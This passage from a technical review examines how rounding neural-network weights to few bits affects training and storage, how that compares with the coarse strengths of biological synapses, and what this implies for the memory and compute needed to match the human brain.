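Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues dispute the role of training data. They rounded the weights in hundreds of intermediate versions of openly released models, which had up to 32 billion weights and were trained on up to 15 trillion tokens. In SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, the damage from 4-bit rounding rose early in training and then stayed almost level through about 10 trillion tokens. It rose sharply only when the developers reduced the learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the weights.

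Developers normally reduce the learning rate towards the end of training to lower the loss. In the main experiments by Kumar and colleagues, the rate fell gradually throughout each run, so it was hard to separate the effect of more data from that of the falling rate. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained small networks with a constant rate followed by a short decline. The damage from quantization was about the same after 10 billion tokens as after 100 billion in a network with 160 million weights. With 70 million weights, it still grew with more data, but more slowly than with a rate that fell throughout training.

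Kumar and colleagues had also tried a schedule that lowered the learning rate linearly, and still found that more training data made rounding more harmful. But the learning rate fell throughout those runs too. Data probably has some effect in small networks that train for a very long time, but it is not the main reason that large modern models become harder to round.

The damage from rounding also depends on how developers train the network. Rounding did less damage to networks trained with higher learning rates, even when their loss before rounding was about the same. Averaging the weights from several points in training also reduced the damage. At 3 bits, a network averaged this way had a lower loss than any network whose learning rate had declined in the usual way, although its loss before rounding had been slightly higher.

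Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues link these results to the shape of the loss around the final weights. A high learning rate and averaging tend to leave the network in a flat region, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, while lowering the rate lets it settle into a narrower one. The flat regions resemble the dense clusters of perceptron solutions, in which many nearby sets of weights also work. The evidence linking the results to the loss shape is correlational, and the researchers present the link as a hypothesis.

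*Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (Kim, Saha and colleagues, 2026) keeps the idea of an effective number of weights but adds a constant error for each number format. In the formula of Kumar and colleagues, a big enough network can make up for any loss of precision, whereas a constant error would remain however large the network became.

Such an error can arise even with a single weight. Suppose the best value for the weight is 0.25, but only whole numbers are allowed, and the loss is the squared distance from 0.25. The best allowed value is 0, with a loss of 0.0625. Whenever the rounded weight is 0, training pushes the master weight up, and once the master weight reaches 0.5, the rounded weight jumps to 1. Training then pushes the master weight back down. The rounded weight is eventually at 1 a quarter of the time, so the average loss is 0.1875, and longer training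 does not reduce it.

Kim and colleagues tested their formula on 375 training runs of networks with up to 910 million weights. They fitted it to smaller networks or shorter runs and used it to predict the rest. Its predictions were more accurate than those of an earlier law that left out the constant errors, though in these runs both were typically within about 0.1% of the true loss.

In one network with 430 million weights, rounding to 4 bits in only the forward pass raised the loss by 0.94%. This included rounding the signals as well as the weights, so rounding only the weights might raise it less. Nobody has shown that the increase stays the same in networks hundreds of times larger.

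The two laws imply different optimal precisions for training. Kumar and colleagues calculated that 7 to 8 bits would be best at any compute budget. Kim and colleagues predict that the best precision rises with the budget, because the constant error makes up a growing share of the remaining loss.

Researchers also disagree about the best precision for a fixed amount of memory. Kumar and colleagues' formula puts it near 3 bits. Liu and colleagues found that ternary, 2-bit and 3-bit networks were about equally good and usually beat 4-bit ones, while 1-bit networks did clearly worse. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) fitted a similar formula and found that more weights are always a better use of memory than more bits per weight, even at the lowest precisions.

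*1-Bit Wonder* got better results by placing the allowed values where the weights cluster rather than spacing them evenly, so part of the disagreement may come from differences in method. The optimum was below 4 bits in all three results. A network with more weights also performs more multiplications, so memory is not the only resource to consider.

### Information stored per weight

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*, used invented biographies to measure how much information a trained network holds per weight. They chose each person's details, such as birth date, university and employer, at random from lists, so they knew how much information the network had to learn. For example, a city chosen from a list of 200 carries log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits.

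Networks trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits of facts per weight, while those trained on each fact 100 times stored about 1 bit. Rounding the weights to 8 bits after training did not reduce the amount stored, but rounding to 4 bits cut it to about 0.7 bits per weight.

At 4 bits, Allen-Zhu and Li's networks lost nearly two-thirds of their stored facts, while Qwen3-32B's scores barely dropped. One likely reason for the difference is that the researchers had filled their networks close to capacity with arbitrary facts, which left little room for rounding error. Benchmarks mostly test skills and widely repeated knowledge, which a network may store more robustly. A model can therefore keep its benchmark scores after rounding and still lose some of its rarest facts.

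Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained networks on random sequences of tokens, which have no patterns to learn. They measured how many fewer bits it took to describe the sequences using the trained network. As they added more sequences, the total savings levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the figure only from about 3.5 to 3.8, so almost none of the extra bits stored additional data.

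The figures of 2 and 3.6 bits measure something different from the 4.7 bits estimated for synapses in CA1. The synapse estimate comes from counting distinguishable sizes, so its counterpart in an artificial network is the width of the number format, which was 16 or 32 bits in Morris and colleagues' experiments. Their figure of 3.6 bits corresponds to storage capacity per synapse, which theorists have calculated for the perceptron.

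The number of bits used to represent each weight limits how much a network can store. A network with ternary weights can hold at most 1.58 bits per weight, so it would need at least 2.3 times as many weights to match a 16-bit network, which can memorize about 3.6 bits per weight.

This limit counts zero weights as well as nonzero ones. Musat proves that in some networks with fixed-precision weights, the positions of the nonzero weights can carry far more information than their values. With a million nonzero weights, the positions could carry up to about 20 bits per nonzero weight. The proof covers specially constructed networks that apply the same layer repeatedly and does not show that ordinary training would find such arrangements.

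No one has made measurements like those of Allen-Zhu and Li or Morris and colleagues in a brain. Doing so would require knowing exactly what an animal had learned, how much of it the animal could recall, and how many synapses stored the memory.

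## Experiments on artificial networks: training with few-bit weights

A network that runs well on 4-bit weights usually can't be trained with 4-bit weights alone. It runs well as long as each weight is close to a good value, but training finds that value through many small updates, which ordinary rounding would erase. Keeping a higher-precision master copy of the weights preserves these updates, and rounding at random preserves them on average.

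### How small updates disappear

In each training step, the network processes a batch of examples (the forward pass). The backward pass then works back from the errors to find each weight's gradient, which is how quickly the error would rise if that weight increased. The simplest method then subtracts the gradient times the learning rate from each weight.

Suppose a 4-bit weight has allowed values 0.1 apart, its current value is 0.3, and each training step adds 0.001. The result, 0.301, is rounded to the nearest allowed value, which is 0.3, so the weight stays there even after a million identical steps. A learning rate 60 times as high would raise the update to 0.06, enough for the weight to round up to 0.4. But then a single batch could move the weight by a full 0.1, and much of the update from one batch is noise that later batches cancel.

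A master weight adds up the small changes. It starts at 0.300, and the network uses the rounded value, 0.3. After 51 increases of 0.001, the master weight is 0.351, so the rounded weight changes to 0.4. If later batches had decreased the master weight instead, they would have cancelled the earlier increases, and the rounded weight would have stayed at 0.3.

Stochastic rounding needs no second copy of the weights. The value 0.301 lies 1% of the way from 0.3 to 0.4, so the weight is rounded up to 0.4 with probability 0.01 and otherwise stays at 0.3. The average change is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, which equals the intended update.

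| Method | Weight after 100 updates of 0.001 |
|---|---|
| Rounding to nearest | 0.3 |
| Master weight | 0.4 |
| Stochastic rounding | 0.4 on average (37% chance of 0.3, 37% of 0.4, 26% of 0.5 or more) |

Stochastic rounding can make the change in a single weight inaccurate, but these errors largely average out over many weights. If 10,000 such weights jump independently, their average change after 100 updates would be 0.1, with a standard error of 0.001.

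A lower learning rate makes the jumps rarer but no smaller, so reducing it late in training does less to settle the weights than in ordinary training. *Beyond Shadow Weights* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that for weights that jump between fixed values, the guaranteed improvement stops at a floor that depends on the spacing of the values. It also shows that no method could avoid such a floor in every case.

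### What a master weight records

Training with rounded weights can leave a network with a lower loss on those weights than on the master weights they are rounded from. Xu and colleagues further trained Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion weights, in this way. With three levels per weight, the loss fell from 16.75 to 5.92 on the rounded weights but rose from 2.99 to 26.68 on the master weights. At 4 bits, it fell from 3.68 to 3.23 on the rounded weights and rose from 2.99 to 3.47 on the master weights.

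This kind of training computes gradients from the rounded network, so it doesn't ensure that the master copy would work as a network by itself. The master copy records how close each weight is to jumping to its next rounded value. Xu and colleagues found that at 4 and 8 bits, the share of weights that jumped in a given step was close to the size of the update divided by the spacing between rounded values. Stochastic rounding follows the same rule, but it starts afresh at every step because it has no master weight to accumulate earlier updates.

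A master weight can itself be too coarse. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, the allowed values near 0.3 are about 0.002 apart, so rounding to the nearest one erases any update smaller than about 0.001. Xu and colleagues saw this late in training, when many BF16 master weights stopped changing. The problem went away with 32-bit master weights, whose values near 0.3 are about 0.00000003 apart.

### From binary weights to 8-bit training

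BinaryConnect, published in 2015, trained networks whose weights took only two values when the network ran. In binary networks of this kind, the forward and backward passes need only the sign bit of each stored weight, but the update needs all the bits (Guan, Zeng and Seok, 2017, *Recursive Binary Neural Network Learning Model with 2.28b/Weight Storage Requirement*).

Guan and colleagues realised that a weight needs those extra bits only during training. They trained a small network with 16 bits per weight, kept the sign bits, and reused the other 15 bits to store a new set of weights, which they trained next. After six rounds, 155 kilobytes held 555,800 binary weights, or 2.28 bits each, and the network misclassified about 2.6% of handwritten digits. With the same storage, the ordinary method's error rate was about one percentage point higher. But each finished set of weights was frozen,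 so later training could not change it.

For large language models, the main benefit of training at low precision is faster multiplication. DeepSeek-V3, a model from late 2024, used 8-bit numbers for much of its training arithmetic. Nikdan, Zandieh and colleagues note in *ECO* (2026) that it still accumulated updates in high-precision copies of its weights, and they describe this type of 8-bit training as largely lossless. In their own test with 800 million weights, rounding weights and signals to 8 bits in the forward pass raised the loss by 0.15% compared with 16-bit arithmetic.

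### Training large models with 4-bit arithmetic

In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), NVIDIA trained a model with 12 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens, using its 4-bit format for most of the multiplication. Much of the system stayed at higher precision:

| Quantity | Precision |
|---|---|
| Weights, signals and gradients entering the multiplications in 84% of linear layers | 4 bits, plus shared scales |
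| The same quantities in the other 16% | 16 bits |
| Embeddings, attention calculations and normalisation | 16 or 32 bits |
| Master weights, accumulated gradients and the optimizer's running averages | 32 bits |

NVIDIA compared this model with one trained in 8 bits. The 4-bit model's loss was less than 1% higher for most of the run, and the gap widened to slightly over 1.5% when the learning rate fell near the end. The two models scored about the same on most benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the 8-bit model 62.62%. The 4-bit model averaged lower on coding tests, at 56.7% compared with 59.5%, though NVIDIA suspects that noise in the tests explains the difference.

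NVIDIA applied stochastic rounding to the gradients, not the weights. Rounding a gradient to nearest can introduce the same error at every step, for example by turning small gradients into zero, and these errors add up in the master weights. Stochastic rounding makes the errors random, so they largely cancel over many steps. The 12-billion-weight model needed stochastic rounding of its gradients to train properly, but using it in the forward pass made the results worse. The forward pass uses each rounded number immediately, so the size of each error matters more there than the average error over many steps.

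Stochastic rounding produces larger individual errors than rounding to nearest because it sometimes picks the more distant value. In *Quartet II*, Panferov, Schultheis and colleagues (2026) calculated that its mean squared error is 2.6 times as large for normally distributed numbers in NVIDIA's format. Their alternative applies a random rotation to groups of 128 numbers, rounds to nearest, and then adjusts the shared scales so that the result is still right on average. Only the scales need stochastic rounding, and the error is 4% above that of rounding to nearest.

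This work builds on Quartet, a 2025 method for training with 4-bit numbers. According to *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026), Quartet linked rounding errors in the forward pass to how efficiently a network uses its weights, and bias in the backward pass to how efficiently it uses its data. This extends the precision scaling law's idea of an effective number of weights.

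Agrusa and colleagues combined several such methods and trained two models on a trillion tokens each, keeping the last 15% of the layers at 16 bits. When they used 4 bits for every layer of the smaller model, which has 8 billion weights, training became unstable and broke down after 300 billion tokens. A similar method with no high-precision layers had worked on small models in short runs. The ranking of the methods also kept changing until well past 150 billion tokens, so short experiments are a poor guide to whether low-precision training will remain stable in long runs.

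The largest run was NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a model with 550 billion weights that trained on 20 trillion tokens.

| Model | Training tokens | Compared with | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, 12 billion weights | 10 trillion | 8-bit training | under 1%, rising to just over 1.5% |
| Agrusa and colleagues, 8 billion | 1 trillion | 16-bit training | under 1.2% |
| Agrusa and colleagues, 30 billion | 1 trillion | 16-bit training | under 0.81% |
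| *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, 550 billion | 20 trillion | short 16-bit continuations | under 0.4% on average |

The last figure is an estimate, because NVIDIA did not train a second 550-billion-weight model entirely in 16 bits. It took copies of the model at 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, trained each for another 74 billion tokens in 16 bits, and compared their losses with the original model's. The gap was just under 0.3% for the first copy and just over 0.3% for the second. It was almost zero for the third, but an instability was raising the loss at both precisions. A model trained in 16 bits from the start might have reached a lower loss than these copies did.

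Larger networks seem to lose less from few-bit training. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports a gap of under 1% for a small model and under 0.6% for a larger one. The remaining gap may have little practical effect. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that switching to 8 bits late in training lowered the loss but gave no lasting improvement on any benchmark.

### Rare facts take more repetitions

A small difference in average loss can accompany a larger difference in how many exposures a network needs to learn facts. Lu and Zhang (*What the Loss Curve Misses*, 2026) trained small networks on invented biographies that appeared between 1 and 256 times. They simulated NVIDIA's 4-bit format and kept 32-bit master weights throughout. When the training data contained only biographies, the 4-bit networks needed 1.32 times as many exposures as 16-bit networks to recall the same share of facts, although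 their loss was only 0.5% higher. When the biographies were mixed into web text, the 4-bit networks needed 1.52 times as many exposures, and their loss was 2% higher.

This does not show up in the average loss because the average mostly reflects common material, which both networks have already learned. Part of the deficit comes from rounding when the network recalls a fact. Measured in exposures, though, most of the deficit remains when both networks are tested with 16-bit arithmetic, where the factors are 1.26 and 1.30.

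Lu and Zhang traced much of the lost efficiency to noise in the gradients. Adam, the optimizer they used, divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's typical size. Rounding noise increases that estimate, so every useful update shrinks. The noise also makes up a larger share of each update. Raising the learning rate restores the size of the updates but also amplifies the noise, and in the experiments it did not recover the lost efficiency. Noisy gradients therefore make training less efficient even with a precise master copy of the weights.

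### Training without a precise copy

Master weights take up a lot of memory, so several groups have tried to remove them. Nikdan and colleagues trained networks with 8-bit weights and no master copy. The table gives the increase in loss over ordinary 16-bit training with 32-bit master weights.

| Method | 30 million weights | 100 million | 430 million | 800 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit with master weights | 0.03% | 0.12% | 0.10% | 0.15% |
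| No master copy, rounding to nearest | failed | failed | failed | failed |
| No master copy, stochastic rounding | 2.3% | 4.0% | 7.2% | 16.5% |
| No master copy, stochastic rounding and ECO | 0.24% | 0.26% | 0.30% | 0.37% |

Stochastic rounding alone prevented failure, but its results fell further behind as the networks grew. This eight-bit format uses four bits for range and only three for digits, so neighbouring values are mostly 7 to 12.5% apart. That is not much finer than the 17% between neighbouring synapse sizes in the CA1 count.

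ECO, the method Nikdan and colleagues propose, saves the part of each update that rounding would discard by adding it to momentum, the running average of recent gradients that optimizers already keep. If an update of 0.001 is too small to change a weight, later updates grow until one is large enough to change it. The method also worked when they fine-tuned an already trained 16-billion-weight model with 4-bit weights. It matched training with master weights on six benchmarks, while training without either master weights or ECO failed.

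However, ECO mostly moves the precise information into the optimizer's running averages instead of removing it. Nikdan and colleagues calculate that memory falls from 12 bytes per weight to 9, of which one holds the 8-bit weight and eight hold the running averages. Training therefore still takes 72 bits per weight, although the network runs on 8.

Xu and colleagues developed QAR, a method that makes each weight jump at random, as in stochastic rounding, but at low precision favours the weights with the strongest gradients. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a model with 3 billion weights, using QAR and using ordinary training with master weights, and compared the perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. At 8 bits the two methods were practically equal (11.06 for QAR and 11.09 with master weights), and at 4 bits QAR was slightly worse (14.41 and 14.15). With three possible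 values per weight, QAR did better (202 and 359), but both networks were too damaged to be useful.

QAR also keeps two 16-bit running averages for each weight, so a 4-bit weight takes 36 bits during training. The results are for models that had already been trained on language at high precision, which is an easier test than training from scratch.

### Random switching in synapses

The all-or-none jumps that O'Connor and colleagues recorded look like stochastic rounding. If each pairing of stimulus and raised voltage gives a synapse only some chance of jumping, many synapses together can register a change too small for any one of them to register alone.

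The recordings fit random switching and a hidden counter, which adds up pairings until it reaches a threshold, equally well. A fixed one-in-eight chance per pairing would give about the observed spread of 1 to 26 pairings before a jump. Synapses that added up pairings, much as master weights add up updates, would also give this spread if they started at different distances from their thresholds. Potentiating and resetting one synapse several times could help separate the two explanations, because only a counter should need a similar number of pairings each time.

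The jumps were also much coarser than in most artificial networks. One jump roughly doubled a synapse's strength, whereas one step of a 4-bit weight is a fifteenth of its range. Stochastic rounding produces the correct average change only because a computer sets the probability of each jump in proportion to the update. Nobody has shown that a synapse's chance of switching tracks the required change that closely.

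Unreliable transmitter release, unlike stochastic rounding, affects one spike at a time and leaves the stored strength unchanged. In *Stochastic Synapses Enable Efficient Brain-Inspired Learning Machines* (Neftci, Pedroni and colleagues, 2015), each model synapse passes on a spike with a fixed probability. This randomness helped the network explore possible states and kept it from relying too much on particular connections.

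### Hidden state and master weights

A synapse's hidden state resembles a master weight because both affect how easily the strength will change without affecting the present output. The finding that a network can perform very badly when run with its master weights strengthens the comparison. A synapse's hidden variables could simply record how close it is to switching, without containing a finer version of its strength.

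A synapse would need considerable hidden state to accumulate small updates as exactly as a master weight does. In the example with updates of 0.001, the master weight passes through 100 positions between one rounded value and the next, which requires 6.6 bits in addition to the 4 visible ones. Combining the two remedies would reduce this requirement. A counter with 10 positions that advanced with probability 0.1 at each update would need only 3.3 hidden bits, but it would add some noise.

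No known part of a synapse works as a separate, exact memory like a master weight. A master weight keeps its value indefinitely when training stops, but synapses drift even in silent tissue. An update from 0.300 to 0.301 changes a master weight by 0.3%, while a large spine in the slice measurements drifts by about 26% in a day. If hidden variables drifted as much as spine sizes do, they would lose such small changes almost at once. CaMKII's running total of calcium signals may be closer to momentum, since both are temporary records of recent activity.

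Another difference is that the hidden variables in the cascade and Benna–Fusi models mainly protect old memories from new ones, while a master weight accumulates updates too small to change the few-bit weight individually. One mechanism might do both, but evidence that a synapse does one doesn't show that it does the other.

### Learning from single experiences

Language models learn slowly, from shuffled data that repeats important facts many times. In Lu and Zhang's web-text experiments, both the 4-bit and the 16-bit networks rarely learned a fact they had seen eight times or fewer. These networks were small, and larger ones may need fewer repetitions. A person can remember an event after experiencing it once, and has to store it while still using everything learned before.

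Learning from one event requires large weight changes, which coarse weights can represent. If an update is as big as the gap between two levels, rounding does not erase it, so the synapse needs neither a high-precision master weight nor a random jump between levels. This kind of memory therefore does not need the extra precision that artificial training does. The greater danger is that new events overwrite old ones.

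Learning a skill over thousands of repetitions is closer to how artificial networks learn. If each repetition calls for only a slight change, coarse synapses would lose that change unless they accumulated such changes in hidden state, or unless enough of them switched at random for the errors to average out.

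## What coarse synapses imply for the cost of matching the brain

A computer that matched the human brain would need enough memory to do the job of the brain's synapses and enough processing power to use that memory. Storing a synapse's strength takes little memory if it holds only a few bits, but synapses might be coarse for several reasons, and each implies different requirements for the computer.

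### Three readings of coarse synapses

One view is that a synapse needs only a few bits, so a machine can match each one with a few bits. The best support for this view comes from engineering and theory. Large language models usually run almost as well on 4-bit weights as on 16-bit ones, and a perceptron with 16-level weights stores about 95% as much as one with weights of unlimited precision.

One interpretation is that the brain makes up for coarse synapses in other ways, such as hidden synaptic state, duplicate synapses or averaging over many spikes. Matching the brain would then take more memory or computation than the visible precision of its synapses suggests. The best support for this comes from training artificial networks, where one method uses 72 bits per weight to train a network that runs on 8. Brains never stop learning, so a machine that copied only the visible synaptic strengths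 might perform well at first but lose old memories as it formed new ones.

One interpretation is that the brain uses many coarse synapses where fewer precise weights would do, because cells, unlike engineers, have to work with noisy molecules and a limited energy supply. Barrett and van Rossum found that when a neuron has many two-level synapses, the information it can store grows only with the square root of their number. A hundred times as many synapses therefore store only ten times as much, so a machine with a better storage method might not need most of them.

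The computing power needed also depends on what the machine has to match. Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) asks how much would be enough to perform any cognitive task the brain can, whatever method the machine uses. Whole brain emulation would instead copy a particular brain, synapse by synapse. An emulation's builders could leave out surplus synapses only if they knew which ones were surplus.

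### Memory for the whole brain

Most estimates that Carlsmith reviews put the number of synapses between 10^14 and 10^15. At 4.7 bits each, 10^14 synapses take 4.7 × 10^14 bits, or about 59 terabytes.

| Bits per synapse | Basis | Memory for 10^14 synapses | Memory for 10^15 synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two strengths | 12.5 TB | 125 TB |
| 4.7 | 26 sizes, as in CA1 | 59 TB | 590 TB |
| 8 | 256 strengths | 100 TB | 1,000 TB |
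| 16 | A common format for artificial weights | 200 TB | 2,000 TB |
| 46 | Upper limit for a chain of 12 variables, mostly hidden | 575 TB | 5,750 TB |

Storing each synapse in 16 bits instead of 4.7 takes 3.4 times as much memory, while the number of synapses is uncertain by a factor of ten. A better count of synapses would therefore narrow the estimate of total memory more than a better measurement of their precision. Hidden state matters about as much as the synapse count, because including it raises the figure from 4.7 bits per synapse to 46, almost ten times as many.

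A machine also has to record which neurons each synapse connects. Identifying one neuron among 10^11 takes log₂(10^11), or about 36.5 bits. If the machine stores a list of targets for each neuron, each synapse takes 41.2 bits with a 4.7-bit strength and 52.5 bits with a 16-bit strength, so the coarser strength saves only 22%. Because the order of the targets does not matter, a neuron with 10,000 targets needs only about 25 bits per address, and this could be reduced further because most connections are local. The address would probably still take more memory than the strength.

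Published memory budgets show the same pattern. In a 2008 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg and Bostrom allowed 8 bytes for each of 10^15 connections in a network of spiking neurons, or 8,000 terabytes in total. Four of the 8 bytes are for addresses, and the other four hold four one-byte variables. They also list an estimate by Fiala that gives each synapse 8 bits of state and 120 bits of identifiers. A later essay, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, assumes 170 trillion synapses and on the order of 100 bits to specify each one, which comes to about 2,100 terabytes. Storing each synapse's strength at 4.7 bits would take up about 5% of that.

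Sandberg and Bostrom assume one byte per variable at nearly every level of biological detail, so their memory estimates depend on how many variables the machine has to track. Tracking ten electrical variables in each of 10^15 compartments (small sections of a cell) takes 10,000 terabytes. Tracking 100 chemicals in each of 10^16 compartments takes a million terabytes. If those chemicals matter to what the brain can do, matching it takes far more memory than storing its synaptic strengths, and the precision of those strengths hardly affects the total.

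Lack of memory has already constrained one simulation. In 2005, Eugene Izhikevich simulated 10^11 neurons and 10^15 synapses. Storing the weights would have taken about 10,000 terabytes, so his program regenerated the connections whenever it needed them. Simulating one second of activity took 50 days on 27 processors. This method requires connections that follow a formula, so it would not work for strengths that depend on what a particular person has learned.

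An estimate of what people learn gives a far smaller figure. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, Landauer (1986) used memory experiments to estimate that people learn about 2 bits per waking second, or 1.5 billion bits over a lifetime. That is about 190 megabytes, or one bit for every 67,000 synapses even if the brain has only 10^14 synapses. The estimate supports the surplus reading, but it probably leaves out much of what synapses hold, including motor skills and wiring from development.

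Knoblauch and colleagues note that the number of possible synaptic states sets only an upper limit on how much information a brain can retrieve. This is partly why the two kinds of estimate differ. An emulation must store the states, but a machine that only performs the same tasks needs just the information the brain can use.

### Precision in estimates of computing power

Carlsmith measures computing power in floating-point operations (FLOPs), single arithmetic steps such as an addition. Multiplying 10^14 to 10^15 synapses by an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second gives 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events per second. The low estimate is one FLOP per event, to add the synapse's weight to the receiving cell's voltage. No multiplication is needed because a spike either arrives or does not. The high estimate is 100 FLOPs per event, to cover the way each response rises and fades and other possible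 complications. The total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOPs per second.

Carlsmith cites estimates of synaptic precision ranging from two distinguishable strengths (1 bit) to the 4.7 bits from CA1, along with an estimate of 6 to 7 bits for quantities such as a cell's voltage. He guesses that 8-bit operations would be adequate and does not specify precision after that. His guess fits the reading that coarse synapses take little compute to match, and it leaves some room for the running total, which needs more precision than the individual weights.

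Precision is one of the smaller uncertainties in the calculation.

| Quantity | Range | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per synaptic strength | 4.7 to 16 | 3.4 |
| Number of synapses | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10 |
| Average spikes per second | 0.1 to 1 | 10 |
| FLOPs per synaptic event | 1 to 100 | 100 |
| FLOPs per second for all neurons to decide when to fire | 10^13 to 10^21 | 100 million |

The last row ranges from the simple units in artificial networks to a deep network trained to imitate one detailed model neuron. Carlsmith doubts that the models that need the most compute are necessary. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOPs per second would be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and gives less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10^21.

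Earlier estimates treated precision inconsistently. Carlsmith quotes Bostrom (1998), who assumed that each signal at a synapse contains 5 bits and counted every bit as an operation. Freitas (1996) assumed one bit per signal and then divided by 64, because supercomputers of the time processed 64 bits at once. The same synaptic event therefore counts as 5 operations in Bostrom's estimate and 1/64 of an operation in Freitas's, a 320-fold difference caused by their assumptions and counting methods.

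Coarse weights reduce data transfer more than they reduce arithmetic. If a machine fetches one weight for every synaptic event, it must read 5.9 to 590 terabytes per second at 4.7 bits per weight, and 20 to 2,000 at 16 bits. Carlsmith assumes in his estimates that memory and data transfer are never the bottleneck, though he notes that they often are in practice.

Hidden variables would probably add less to the arithmetic than to the memory. In Benna and Fusi's chain, each variable changes about a quarter as fast as the one before it, so a program could update it a quarter as often. The updates for the whole chain would total at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 1.33 times those for the first variable, however long the chain is. But hidden variables keep changing when no spikes arrive, and Carlsmith's count of synaptic events doesn't include updates during silent periods. Updating the first variable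 of every synapse once a second would add 10^14 to 10^15 updates per second, about as many as there are synaptic events.

### The price of averaging over copies

Duplicate synapses could make up for coarseness if their errors averaged out. Suppose K synapses carry the same signal to the same cell, and each strength differs from its intended value by an independent random error with standard deviation σ. The average of the K strengths then has an error of σ/√K. Over a fixed range, the number of distinguishable levels is inversely proportional to the error, so it grows by a factor of √K. Taking the base-2 logarithm gives the gain:

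extra bits = log₂(√K) = ½·log₂(K)

Each extra bit therefore requires four times as many copies. Going from 4.7 to 8 bits adds 3.3 bits, which takes 2^(2 × 3.3), or about 97 copies.

| Precision of the average | Synapses needed |
|---|---|
| 4.7 bits | 1 |
| 5.7 bits | 4 |
| 6.7 bits | 16 |
| 8 bits | 97 |
| 16 bits | 6.4 million |

A computer can store an 8-bit number in two 4-bit memory cells because it reads them separately, one as the leading digits and the other as the trailing digits. But a neuron adds its inputs, so if one synapse held the leading digits, the noise in its strength would obscure the trailing digits held by the other.

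Most connections have too few synapses for this kind of averaging to add much precision. Among the layer 2/3 cells that Dorkenwald and colleagues mapped, 89% of observed connections had one synapse and none had more than five. Five independent synapses add 1.2 bits, and the mean gain across all the observed connections is only 0.06 bits. The synapse counts would have to be too low by a huge factor for duplication to give most connections 8-bit precision.

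Copies could instead be spread across neurons. If 97 neurons fired in the same way and each formed one synapse on the same cell, their combined effect would be as precise as one 8-bit weight. A cell with 10,000 inputs would then have about 100 precise inputs. Errors that the neurons share limit the benefit, however. If a fraction c of the error variance is common to all of them, the variance of the average is

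σ²·[c + (1 − c)/K]

With c = 0.1, the variance cannot fall below a tenth of its original value, so the gain is at most ½·log₂(10), or 1.7 bits, however many neurons take part.

A neuron's total input can also be precise when its individual weights are not. Suppose 100 synapses of similar strength are active and each is off by 8.3% in a random direction. Their total is off by only about 0.8%, even if the inputs come from different neurons carrying different signals. This supports the view that a few bits per synapse are enough to match the brain, because the averaging doesn't require dedicated copies of each synapse. However, the errors average out less when the outcome depends on a few strong synapses.

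Redundancy across neurons may have other uses. *Maximization of Learning Speed in the Motor Cortex Due to Neuronal Redundancy* found that, in a model of the motor cortex, learning was faster the more the neurons outnumbered the task's constraints. Many patterns of activity then solve the task, so the network needs to change less to reach one. Extra neurons also made the model more robust to noise. *Frozen algorithms*, a review of how wiring helps learning, describes circuits in the insect brain and the cerebellum that spread their inputs over a much larger layer of cells, which makes similar inputs easier to tell apart.

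A machine does not need duplicate synapses even where the brain uses them. Describing 97 synapses at 4.7 bits each takes 456 bits, but if only their average matters, a machine can replace them with one 8-bit weight. Duplication means the brain uses more synapses than a machine would need weights, which fits the surplus reading. Slow averaging is similar. Twin synapses in CA1 may have to average over as many as 1,300 spikes to match each other as closely as they do, but a machine could keep that count in 11 bits or set the weight directly. Of the three ways to make up for coarseness, only hidden state clearly increases the resources a machine needs to match a synapse.

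### Rounding the weights of a simulated cortex

In *Prominent characteristics of recurrent neuronal networks are robust against low synaptic weight resolution*, Dasbach, Tetzlaff and colleagues (2021) tested coarse weights in a simulated network of almost 80,000 spiking neurons and about 299 million connections. The network models the tissue under one square millimetre of cortex. Its weights come from three normal distributions, each with a standard deviation equal to 10% of its mean, and they never change.

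The researchers rounded the weights and simulated 15 minutes of activity. They compared how often cells fired, how irregular the intervals between spikes were, and how closely cells fired together. They counted rounding as harmless if the rounded network's activity differed from the original's no more than the activity of two randomly generated versions of the original network differed from each other.

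With a simple rounding method, the network needed about 16 values for each type of connection. The method divided a range of ten standard deviations into equal bins and moved each weight to the centre of its bin. With two bins, every weight ended up 2.5 standard deviations from the mean, so the weights were 2.5 times too spread out. Three bins happened to give nearly the right spread and worked better than four.

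Dasbach and colleagues then chose values that preserved the spread of the weights exactly. Typical excitatory weights, which had a mean of 87.8 picoamperes and a standard deviation of 8.8, became either 79.0 or 96.6. Two values were enough because each neuron sums thousands of inputs, and in this type of network the mean and variance of the total determine how it fires.

In a more realistic version, where some neurons had more inputs than others, the researchers could replace every weight with the average for its type. This left only three weight values in the entire network and saved 2.39 gigabytes. Differences in the number of inputs had far more effect than differences in weight. By their formula, removing all variation in the weights changed the variance of the cells' average input by only about 1%.

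These results support the view that low-precision synapses are enough to reproduce the general character of cortical activity. They are much weaker evidence about memory, because the network's weights were random rather than learned. Giving every synapse in a real brain the average strength for its type would erase whatever those strengths had stored, yet might barely change the same three measures. The weights also varied much less than real synapses, whose spine heads range 60-fold to 100-fold in volume. Dasbach and colleagues cite a model with a more realistic spread, including a few very strong synapses, that seemed to need at least 4 bits.

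In one study, nonlinear processing in dendrites let model neurons compute with much coarser weights. If real neurons do this, a machine that matches the brain would need less memory for weights but would have to simulate more complex cells. That would favour the reading that coarse synapses require extra computation elsewhere. In Carlsmith's estimate, this extra computation would count towards firing decisions rather than synapses.

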